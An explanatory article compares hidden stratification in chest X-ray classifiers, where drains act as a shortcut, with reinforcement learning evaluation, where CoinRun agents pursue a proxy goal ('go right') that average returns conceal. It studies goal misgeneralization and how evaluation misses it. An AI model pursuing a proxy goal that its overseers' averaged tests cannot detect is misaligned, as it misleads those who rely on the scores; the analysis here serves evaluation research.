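# Hidden stratification in reinforcement learning evaluation: how averages over levels, seeds and environment variants conceal shortcuts

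## What is hidden stratification, and what are levels, seeds and variants?

Hidden stratification occurs when a test set contains groups that nobody has labelled, a machine-learning system does much worse on some of these groups than on the rest, and the average score does not show it. The standard example comes from radiology. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network that recognises fourteen conditions on chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The network's overall score for pneumothorax closely matched the good results that other researchers had published, but the network did much worse on X-rays that showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Patients without a drain have not yet been treated, and their lives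 are in danger. The test labels recorded whether a lung had collapsed but not whether a drain was in place, so the overall score did not show the weakness.

A *stratum* is a group of cases that share a feature which may affect performance. When a system sorts cases into classes, a stratum within a class is a *subclass*, and the whole class is its *superclass*. For example, "pneumothorax" is a superclass, and two of its subclasses are "pneumothorax with a drain" and "pneumothorax without a drain". *Hidden stratification* is the presence of unlabelled strata on which performance differs from the average. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trace it to incomplete lists of labels. A single "lung cancer" label covers solid and subsolid tumours, central and peripheral ones, and the largest of these groups can dominate the label's overall score.

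If a test set is divided into groups, some will score lower than others by luck. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in the fuller published version of the same paper, checked for this with CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small photographs in 20 superclasses of five subclasses each. They trained a network on the superclass labels alone and then measured its accuracy on each subclass. The worst subclass could lag its superclass by more than 30 points. When they shuffled the subclass labels within each superclass, creating random groups of the same size, the variance between groups fell by 66% on average, so most of it had come from what the photographs showed. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures before training, accuracy on dolphins dropped by 14 points, but accuracy on the marine mammals superclass dropped by only four.

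The drain is an example of a *shortcut*, a feature or rule that works on the training cases only because it is correlated with what matters. Doctors insert a drain after they have found a collapsed lung, so the two often appear in the same image, and a network can score well by recognising the tube. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) links hidden stratification to shortcut cues such as site-specific artefacts and traces of the healthcare process, and adds that clinically important failures often do not correspond to the information available to developers. This limits the obvious remedy of scoring each subset separately. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* notes that an evaluator can do this only if the data that identify the subsets exist.

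### Agents, rewards and generated levels

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by trial and reward. The program, or *agent*, acts in an *environment*, which in the experiments below is usually a simple video game. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and may receive a *reward*, a number that the designers have attached to certain outcomes. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it acts; formally it gives a probability for each action in each situation. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the *return* is the total reward of an episode. Researchers often discount later rewards, so that the return becomes

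$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return it can expect.

For years, researchers commonly tested agents in the same environments they had trained them in, which made it hard to tell skill from memory. With procedural generation, an algorithm creates new instances of a game on demand, so researchers can test an agent on some it has not seen before. A *level* is one such instance, such as a map or maze.

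The central evidence comes from CoinRun, a game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to measure how well agents cope with unseen levels. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching any of these kills the character. Only the coin gives a reward, which is always the same size. The episode ends when the character dies, takes the coin or has used up 1,000 steps; an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500. Each episode gives the reward once or not at all, so the average undiscounted return is the success rate multiplied by the coin's reward. If the coin is worth 10, a mean return of 9 means that the agent took the coin in 90% of episodes.

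CoinRun generates each level from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. The generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, each with equal probability, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles occur. CoinRun later became the first of 16 generated games in Procgen, a suite for research on generalization that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) released in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Their standard test of generalization trains an agent on a limited set of levels, 500 by default, and scores it on the full range the generator can produce.

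The score in such a test is an average over levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write it as

$$V(\pi;\Lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[V(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\theta$ a level, $\Lambda$ the distribution from which the levels come, and $V(\pi;\theta)$ the expected return on one level. Two policies with the same $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ can fail on entirely different levels.

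### Two kinds of seed, and the variant

"Seed" has two meanings in this literature, sometimes within one paper. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues mention $2^{32}$ level seeds, but also report results "across 5 seeds", meaning five repeated training runs. Papers average results over levels, training runs and versions of the game, and each average can conceal something different.

A *level seed* is the number the generator uses to build a level. In the CoinRun paper, agents with the smaller of two network designs, trained on an unlimited supply of levels, solved about 90% of test levels. This average would be the same whether the failures were spread evenly over the three difficulties or all fell on difficulty 3. In the second case, the agents would have failed on about 30% of the hardest levels.

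A *training seed* fixes the randomness of one training run, so different seeds give different agents. Depending on the set-up, it determines the network's starting weights, the choice of training levels, or both. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes 512 agents trained identically except for the seed. All of them learned to reach a white line in a maze, and each was then tested on 11 variants with two objects to choose from, with 1,000 levels per variant. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A single agent can change a percentage averaged over all 512 by at most 0.2 points, so the average would not reveal this agent's preference.

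An *environment variant* is a version of the environment with one generation rule changed. The most important variant here is a version of CoinRun that places the coin at a random reachable spot. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the ordinary game and tested them on this variant, where the agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Pooling ordinary and moved-coin levels into one score would give a figure between the two results, which would depend on the mixture and wouldn't describe the agent's behaviour in either version.

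Testing on more level seeds cannot replace testing on a variant. In the ordinary game, every seed puts the coin at the far right, so even a test on a million levels would include none with the coin elsewhere. The X-ray test set, by contrast, included patients without drains.

### Why a level seed is a label without meaning

Unlike the X-rays, every generated level has a label, its seed number, which identifies it exactly but doesn't show where the coin is, how many enemies there are or how wide the gaps are. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this kind of generation a black-box process, in which the researcher chooses only the seed. The set of seeds has no structure, so level 1,001 need be no more like level 1,000 than it is like level 70,000. An evaluator who has only a list of seeds and results therefore cannot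 separate the levels with many enemies from those with few.

Other environments take readable settings instead of a seed, such as a colour scheme or a coefficient of friction. An evaluator can then vary only friction and measure how the return changes. Kirk and colleagues found black-box generation in 21 of the 55 environments they catalogued, some of which combine it with readable settings. Obstacle Tower, for example, generates the layout of its levels from a seed but lets the researcher control most of the visual features.

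When only the seed is available, measuring the effect of one particular feature takes what Kirk and colleagues describe as significant effort. Someone has to label the finished levels or modify the generator to expose the quantities it uses. For instance, CoinRun's program holds the difficulty setting as a number while it builds a level, and a programmer could save that number next to the seed. Radiologists have no equivalent option, because they can't rerun the process that produced a patient. Recording a feature is still easier than controlling it, and Kirk and colleagues warn that setting features to chosen values often takes further work.

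### Wrong goals and lost skills

An agent that fails on some stratum of levels may fail in two quite different ways, and the return alone does not separate them.

A *proxy goal* is a goal that earns the reward in training but differs from the intended goal. "Go right" is a proxy for "get the coin" in ordinary CoinRun because going right always leads to the coin. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for a proxy goal. In CoinRun, such an agent jumps the gaps and dodges the enemies but leaves the coin behind. In a *capability failure*, the agent dies, gets stuck or acts without direction. Langosco, Koch and colleagues illustrate capability failure in their conference slides with a CoinRun agent whose visual input they had corrupted by changing the contrast.

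"Goal" in these definitions describes behaviour. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares two explanations of a recorded run. Either it came from an agent optimising some reward function, or it came from a "device", a policy that optimises nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization means that the return is low and the run is more probable under the agent explanation. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it walked reliably to the goal's former location, and 0.07 when a policy got stuck after its starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers used visible outcomes instead, recording whether the agent died, got stuck, or reached the end without the coin.

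The reward itself is sound in all of this. CoinRun pays for the coin and for nothing else, so an agent that runs past the coin loses return, provided that the test contains levels where running right and taking the coin come apart. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define such levels exactly. With $R$ for the intended goal and $\tilde R$ for the proxy, a level $\theta$ is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

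In words, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A *distinguishing level* is one where pursuing the proxy goal scores worse than pursuing the intended goal. (The formal definition is slightly weaker and requires only that some policy that is best for the proxy is not best for the intended goal.) Moving the coin does not always produce a distinguishing level. If every run to the right must still touch the coin, an agent that runs right collects the reward whichever goal it is pursuing, so its behavior on that level can't be used to tell the two goals apart.

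Abdel Sadek and colleagues regard goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning in classifiers, and they emphasize a shortcut in the reward function that the agent seems to follow. This similarity makes it reasonable to compare X-rays with game levels.

| X-ray classifier | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|
| Image | Level |
| Diagnosis: a collapsed lung | Reward: payment for the coin |
| Chest drain, which often accompanies the diagnosis | End of the level, which always accompanies the coin in training |
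| Missing subclass label: drain or no drain | Unrecorded level feature: where the coin lies |

The second row fits least well. A classifier gives one answer per image, which is right if it matches the label. An agent earns its reward through a long series of actions, so it can miss the coin either because it hit a saw blade halfway through the level or because it was pursuing the wrong goal.

Nobody appears to have applied the term "hidden stratification" to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The two closest papers each differ from hidden stratification in an essential way. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes five models, each fine-tuned on mathematics problems of a single difficulty. Their average scores over all difficulties were nearly identical, which masked real differences between them, but the difficulty grades were known beforehand, so the strata were not hidden. *Stratified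 GRPO* (2025) uses "strata" to mean groups of training runs by language models that search for information, sorted for example by how many searches each run made. It groups the runs to compare rewards fairly during training.

Applying the term to reinforcement learning is therefore an argument by analogy with radiology, and the experiments that support it were run for other purposes. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues wanted to measure overfitting, Langosco and colleagues wanted to show that goal misgeneralization happens, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted to find a training method that prevents it.

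## What did relabelled X-rays show?

The labels supplied with the chest X-rays did not indicate which images showed drains, so someone had to add those labels before measuring the gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding and measuring strata.

*Schema completion* means drawing up a fuller list of subclasses in advance and labelling every test image accordingly. A professional body could agree on the list, and developers could then report a score for each subclass. But the list includes only the subclasses people thought of, and labelling every conceivable subclass may be impossible in practice. The list can also go out of date when a new treatment leaves a new kind of trace on the images.

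In *error auditing*, a reviewer looks for something that the images the network misclassified share and the correctly classified ones mostly lack. This takes less work, because the reviewer labels only the subclasses that look worrying, and it can reveal a subclass that nobody expected. But it depends on the reviewer noticing the pattern, and a rare subclass may produce too few mistakes to show one, even if its error rate is very high.

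*Algorithmic measurement* uses a program to search for subclasses, usually by grouping similar images into clusters. A cluster with a high error rate may correspond to a subclass, but someone still has to work out what its images have in common. The program can separate only subclasses that differ in the features it analyses.

### Hip fractures and upper limbs

The researchers applied schema completion to pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, where an existing network detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. A network of this kind gives each image a score, and its users choose a threshold above which an image counts as positive. *Sensitivity* is the share of true positives that score above the threshold, and *specificity* is the share of true negatives that score below it. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises all possible thresholds at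 once. It equals

$$\text{AUC} = P\left(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\right)$$

which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image $x^+$ gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen negative image $x^-$, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

At its working threshold, the network had a sensitivity of 0.981 on all 643 fractures, but only 0.900 on the 38 subtle ones and 0.911 on the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Both differences were statistically significant, although the network missed only about four subtle fractures and seven cervical ones. The subclass AUCs did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so comparing AUCs alone would not have revealed the lower sensitivity on these subclasses.

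MURA, a public collection of upper-limb X-rays, labels each case only as normal or abnormal. An earlier review, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019), had relabelled 714 of the cases by type of abnormality. A network trained on the original labels reached an AUC of 0.91 on these cases overall, 0.98 on those with metal hardware such as joint replacements, and 0.76 on those with degenerative joint disease. Hardware appeared in 11% of the abnormal cases and degenerative disease in 43%, so the network did worst on the most common subclass.

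One possible explanation is that only 60% of the cases with degenerative disease were labelled abnormal, compared with 92% of those with fractures. According to Oakden-Rayner, the team that built MURA suggested that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. The gap probably matters little to patients, since degenerative disease is rarely an unexpected or urgent finding.

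### The chest drain

The best-known result came from auditing a network's errors on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays whose labels a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the network had missed were in patients without a chest drain, and then labelled the test images for drains. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one.

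A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and a chest drain lets it out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that patients who already have a drain face almost no further risk, so a network that finds mainly these patients is flagging cases doctors already know about. The patients who would benefit from an automatic warning are those without a drain, and a regulator who saw only the overall figure of 0.87 would have had no reason to ask about them.

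The published figures do not fit together as neatly as they first seem to. The paper gives the share of pneumothorax cases with a drain as 80%, in both its 2019 and 2020 versions. If both subclasses face the same negative images, the overall AUC must be the weighted mean

$$\text{AUC} = p\,\text{AUC}_{\text{drain}} + (1-p)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{no drain}}$$

where $p$ is the share of positives with a drain. With $p = 0.80$ this gives about 0.91, not 0.87. An overall AUC of 0.87 would need a share of roughly 59%. The paper also reports sensitivities at a specificity of 0.50, namely 0.94 overall, 0.99 with drains and 0.85 without, and these imply about 64%.

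The three AUCs are not a simple mixture at 80%, perhaps because the 80% describes a different sample. The same number appears in Oakden-Rayner's earlier review, which relabelled only 50 pneumothorax images. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) counted 1,692 positives with drains and 973 without in the collection's standard test set, so 63% had drains. A share of that size would come close to reproducing both sets of figures. Alternatively, the two subclass AUCs may have been calculated with different negatives, in which case the formula does not apply.

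The two papers also differ on the *positive predictive value*, the share of positive calls that are correct. The hidden stratification paper gives 0.90 for cases with a drain and 0.60 for cases without. The earlier review gives 90% for the whole pneumothorax class and 60% for the cases without drains. The review's figures describe the collection's labels, which a radiologist had checked by eye, not a network's predictions. If 80% of those 50 images had drains, the 60% is based on about ten images.

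This affects how much of the gap we can attribute to the shortcut. Suppose that 40% of the drain-free images labelled "pneumothorax" contain no pneumothorax. A perfect detector would score those images like any other negatives, so they would outrank true negatives only half the time, and the detector's AUC on the subclass would be $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.80$. The network's 0.77 is not far below that, so in that case wrong labels alone could account for much of the poor result.

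Oakden-Rayner found that in many of the images with drains, the lung no longer looked collapsed, probably because the treatment had worked. The network still gave these images high scores, which the lung's appearance could not easily explain. The drain tube is the obvious cue for it to have used.

### What clustering found

For algorithmic measurement, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used *k*-means, a standard method that divides points into $k$ groups so that each point belongs to the group with the nearest centre. The points were the test images of one superclass, each represented by the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final output. The procedure had four steps:

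1. Cluster the images with $k$ set to 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn.
2. For each $k$, discard clusters of 100 images or fewer.
3. From the rest, pick the two clusters whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the resulting pairs, keep the one whose centres lie farthest apart.

This worked well on the pneumothorax images, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, although the program had no information about drains. It also gave some separation among the carnivores in CIFAR-100, the collection of small photographs, where bears made up 36% of the high-error cluster and 6% of the low-error cluster.

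On MURA, the clustering barely separated the subclasses. Hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. The AUCs on these two subclasses were 0.98 and 0.76, so the method missed a larger performance gap than the one it had found on the chest X-rays. The researchers concluded that such methods are not yet guaranteed to detect an important subclass. Even on the chest X-rays, the researchers already knew about the drains when they checked the clusters. An auditor without that knowledge would still have had to notice the drains in the clustered images.

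In 70% of its trials, a later clustering method from *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) isolated a group of images showing skin lesions that had needed a biopsy. Automatic searches of this kind are now known as slice discovery.

### Four proposed causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose that a network does badly on a subclass for one or more of four reasons:

- The subclass is rare, so the network sees few examples of it.
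- Its labels are often wrong.
- The features that identify it are subtle.
- It lacks a spurious correlate, such as a drain, that accompanies the diagnosis elsewhere.

The evidence for the first two is the cleanest, because the researchers changed one thing at a time on CIFAR-100. Removing three quarters of the mountain pictures from training cut accuracy on mountains by 19 points and on the superclass by five points. Giving a quarter of the mountain pictures a wrong label cut accuracy on mountains by 17 points and again lowered superclass accuracy by five. Wrong labels had a smaller effect on dolphins, cutting accuracy by five points.

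The causes of the medical results are harder to identify. Cervical hip fractures were rarer than most other types, but subtrochanteric fractures were rarer still, with 29 cases, and the network detected 95.7% of them. On MURA, degenerative disease was poorly labelled and had subtle features, while metal hardware was easy to spot because metal is much denser than anything else on an X-ray.

All four causes are present in the pneumothorax data. Drains could serve as a shortcut, and the cases without them were the smaller group, apparently had worse labels, and included small untreated pneumothoraces, which are subtle and which radiologists commonly miss. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is good evidence of hidden stratification, which requires only that performance differ between unlabelled groups. It is weaker evidence of how much the network relied on drains, because the other three causes could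 also have contributed to the gap.

### Did other researchers find the same gap?

Several studies with other networks and images also found higher scores when the positive images had drains. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CheXpert, a separate collection, and built three test sets that differed only in their positive images. With 24,000 training images, the mean AUC was 0.85 when all the positives had drains, 0.81 when half did and 0.77 when none did. On images from CXR14, with the radiologist's drain labels, the figures were 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66. More training data raised the AUC on every test set but did not remove the gap between all positives having drains and none having them. On CheXpert, that gap was about 0.10 with 4,000 training images and 0.08 with 24,000.

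*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a reproduction on CXR14 that used program-generated drain labels and closely matched the original results. Networks trained on text as well as images behave similarly. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six networks trained to match X-rays with written descriptions. Five did better on pneumothorax with drains than without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based score that adjusts for how rare the disease is. The exception, CXR-CLIP, did no better than chance on pneumothorax in another test, so its lack of a gap is not reassuring.

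Drains were easy to label once someone had thought to look for them. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) had two annotators without medical training examine 3,709 pneumothorax images from CXR14. Both were certain about 3,543. A drain detector trained on their labels reached an AUC of about 0.90 when tested against the radiologist's labels.

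### Networks without a gap

Not every network has this weakness. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) combined three networks that all worked on the lung region instead of the whole X-ray. The combination had an AUC of 0.960 on cases with chest tubes and 0.948 on cases without them.

Their test set also helps with the problem of wrong labels, because radiologists had reviewed the images and settled disagreements about the diagnosis. On this set, an older network of the type that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had examined had an AUC of 0.914 for cases with tubes and 0.816 for cases without. The gap was about ten points, compared with 17 in the original study. The comparison is rough because the test images were different, but it suggests that wrong labels explained only part of the original gap. Tubes were present in 80% of the cases,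 and the subgroup AUCs average to the overall ones, as the formula requires. The main weakness is that only 39 cases had no tubes.

In a larger study, *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested directly for hidden stratification in a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains. Three specialist radiologists labelled the 2,557 test cases. The AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 on cases without a drain. For tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe aside, the AUCs were 0.997 and 0.998. No subgroup was inferior by the study's criterion, which allowed a drop in AUC of up to 0.05.

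Seah and colleagues credit the detailed training labels, since a network trained to report drains as a separate finding should be less likely to treat them as a sign of pneumothorax. They point out that the largest fall, from 0.981 to 0.968, occurred in patients who were not upright, and posture was the only subgroup feature missing from the 124 labelled findings. They call this evidence circumstantial, since a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. Training the same system without the extra labels would have tested the explanation, but the study evaluated only the finished product.

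There are other reasons for caution. The company that sells the system funded the study and employed most of its authors, though one author, Oakden-Rayner, had no such interest. The test cases came from the same population as the training cases, and only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain. The researchers also removed every patient with a drain from the "no drain" subgroup, including those without a pneumothorax. A network that relies on drains would give patients with a drain but no pneumothorax scores that are too high, so leaving them out makes the subgroup easier.

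### Why the choice of negatives matters

An AUC measures how well the network ranks positives above negatives, so a drain can raise or lower it only if one group has drains and the other does not. If all the X-rays have drains, or none do, the network has to use something else to separate the two groups.

Pedersen and colleagues split both sides in this way when they tested MedCLIP, one of the six networks in the 2025 study, and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This small gap is compatible with heavy reliance on the drain. A program had labelled the drains in their negatives, and among five images the researchers checked, three labelled as having no drain did have one. They also attached simple classifiers to successive stages of the network and found that confidence in the positive cases rose sharply near the end, as earlier work had found for small, localised shortcuts.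 But the rise occurred in cases with and without drains, so it is weak evidence about drains in particular.

| Study | AUC with drains | AUC without drains | Negatives used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.77 | Not specified |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 | None with drains |
| Graf and colleagues, older network | 0.914 | 0.816 | Apparently the same for both |
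| Graf and colleagues, new system | 0.960 | 0.948 | Apparently the same for both |
| Seah and colleagues, simple pneumothorax | Not reported | 0.986 | None with drains |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 0.840 | 0.812 | Split by drain, like the positives |

Kina and Petersen (2026) measured the shortcut most directly, in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They trained networks on CheXpert images selected so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases had drains and 75% of the other cases did not. They then tested the networks on two sets. In the *aligned* set, every pneumothorax case had a drain and no negative case did. In the *misaligned* set, this was reversed. A standard network had an AUC of 0.995 on the aligned set and 0.23 on the misaligned set. On the misaligned set, it therefore scored an image with a drain but no pneumothorax above one with a pneumothorax but no drain about 77% of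 the time.

Kina and Petersen explain this through calibration. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the images that receive a score of 0.7 have the disease. Suppose that 75% of training images with drains show a pneumothorax, and 25% of those without. A calibrated network will start from a high estimate whenever it sees a drain and a low one whenever it doesn't, which is accurate on the training data and misleading elsewhere. To put both groups on the same footing, they convert a score $r$ from a group with prevalence $\pi_g$ into a score $r'$ for a common prevalence $\pi^*$. The rule is simplest when written with odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

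$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g} \cdot \frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}$$

With $\pi^* = 0.5$, a score of 0.75 on an image with a drain becomes 0.5, and so does a score of 0.25 on an image without one. Both original scores reflected only whether the image had a drain. The conversion keeps the order of images within each group and changes only how images in one group rank against those in the other.

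The researchers fitted a separate correction for each group on held-out images, weighted so that diseased and healthy cases counted equally. The AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on the misaligned set and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on the aligned set. Since they had not retrained the network, its scores must already have contained some information about the lung itself, which the effect of the drain had obscured. The two test sets held only 100 images between them, so the exact values are uncertain. The correction also requires the drain status of every new image, so it can't be used against a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

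## How can a high average return hide a shortcut?

An average return can hide a shortcut for the same reason that an overall AUC hid the weakness on drain-free X-rays. Both are weighted means, and a group with little weight barely changes them. Drain-free cases made up between a fifth and two fifths of the positive chest X-rays, so the overall score dropped somewhat. In a generated game, the corresponding group can be far smaller.

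Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels, and call the remaining levels ordinary. An agent's average success is then

$$S = (1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{ord}} + \alpha\,s_{\text{dist}}$$

where $s_{\text{ord}}$ is its success rate on ordinary levels and $s_{\text{dist}}$ its success rate on distinguishing ones. Suppose that 1% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy goal succeeds on 98% of the ordinary levels and, because it sometimes runs into the coin by accident, on 10% of the distinguishing ones. Its average is $0.99 \times 0.98 + 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.971$. An agent that goes for the coin and succeeds on 98% of both kinds scores 0.98. The difference is less than one point, which an evaluator could easily put down to a slightly worse training run.

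If 90% of the levels in use are distinguishing, the agent with the shortcut scores 0.188, although it behaves the same way on each level as before. The other agent still scores 0.98.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Agent with the shortcut | Agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 0.001 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| 0.01 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| 0.1 | 0.892 | 0.980 |
| 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.980 |
| 0.9 | 0.188 | 0.980 |

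Even total failure on the distinguishing levels can't lower the average by more than $\alpha$. An evaluator who knows only the average and $\alpha$ can therefore conclude no more than

$$s_{\text{dist}} \geq \frac{S-(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the average must exceed 0.99 to rule out that the agent fails every distinguishing level. Even an average of 0.995, which few agents reach, guarantees success on only half of them.

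Researchers who study spurious correlations in image classifiers deal with this by reporting accuracy on the worst group alongside average accuracy, which requires knowing the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports both, and weights each group in the average by its share of the training data.

### From the weighted sum to a theorem

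Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this arithmetic into a result about training. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1, as success rates do, and they add a measure of how much the proxy goal can cost. A level $\theta$ is *$C$-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal $\tilde R$ falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return for the intended goal $R$:

$$V^R(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - C \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta)$$

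The definition requires only one such policy because a proxy goal often doesn't determine all of a policy's behaviour. For example, in a maze where a mouse should fetch some cheese, the proxy goal might be to visit the top-left corner. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there does as well by the proxy goal as one that goes to the corner and then fetches the cheese.

With $C = 0$, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. A larger $C$ leaves some levels in neither class, because pursuing the proxy goal lowers the return on them, but by no more than $C$. The theorem assumes that no such levels occur in training or in use.

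The mixture of levels changes between training and deployment. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels is $C$-distinguishing, compared with a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels. The researchers worry most about the case where $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

Real training stops before it reaches the best possible policy. To model this, the researchers suppose that training can return any policy whose expected return on the training levels is within some threshold $\varepsilon$ of the best. Theorem 1 then states that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies

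$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C$$

where $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ is the distribution of levels in deployment.

The proof constructs such a policy level by level. On non-distinguishing levels the policy pursues the proxy goal, which by definition loses no return. On each distinguishing level it follows one of the proxy-optimal policies that lose more than $C$. All returns lie between 0 and 1, so the policy can lose at most 1 on any level. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, so its total loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. In deployment, distinguishing levels have weight $\beta$ and the policy loses more than $C$ on each, so its total loss exceeds $\beta C$. The construction assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, since it has to act differently on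 different levels.

The earlier example fits this pattern if the best possible return is 0.98 on both kinds of level. The agent with the shortcut loses 0.88 on each distinguishing level. These levels make up 1% of training, which lowers its average return by $0.01 \times 0.88 = 0.0088$, so it passes if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. They make up 90% of deployment, which lowers its average return by $0.9 \times 0.88 = 0.792$, from 0.98 to 0.188.

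If the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, the evaluator measures the same average return that the agent was trained to maximize. If a failure lowers that average too little for training to correct it, the evaluator will usually not notice it.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows only that training could return a policy of this kind. A policy that fetches the cheese on every level is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to favour some solutions over others that score equally well.

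Even when the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels exceeds $\varepsilon$, safety isn't guaranteed. A policy that loses an amount $L$ on each distinguishing level is still within the threshold whenever $\alpha L \leq \varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it could lose 0.2 on every one of them. Since nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for a given training run in advance, a developer can't use the theorem to determine what percentage of distinguishing levels would be enough.

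*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training that contains no distinguishing situations. The paper is mainly about training a system to report its beliefs honestly, but one of its lemmas applies to any goal. It covers cases when two goals have exactly the same best policies throughout training but very different ones elsewhere. A training method that may return any agent that is fully capable in training may then return one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. This result also shows only what may happen, and it assumes that the method doesn't favor some capable agents over others.

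Actual training methods do produce some models more readily than others, although developers can rarely say which. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. Something as arbitrary as the random seed can affect which model it returns, and these models may behave very differently in deployment.

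They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the highest-scoring model has to use the shortcut. One of their examples is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The ink may carry information that is missing from the rest of the image, so ignoring it would lower the score on similar images. Chest drains seem to belong at least partly in this category, since Kina and Petersen's calibrated network would also raise its estimate when a drain is visible. Running right in CoinRun is different because an agent that goes for the coin gets at least as much reward, so the score doesn't favour the shortcut. The shortcut persists because it loses little or no reward, which makes it a case of underspecification.

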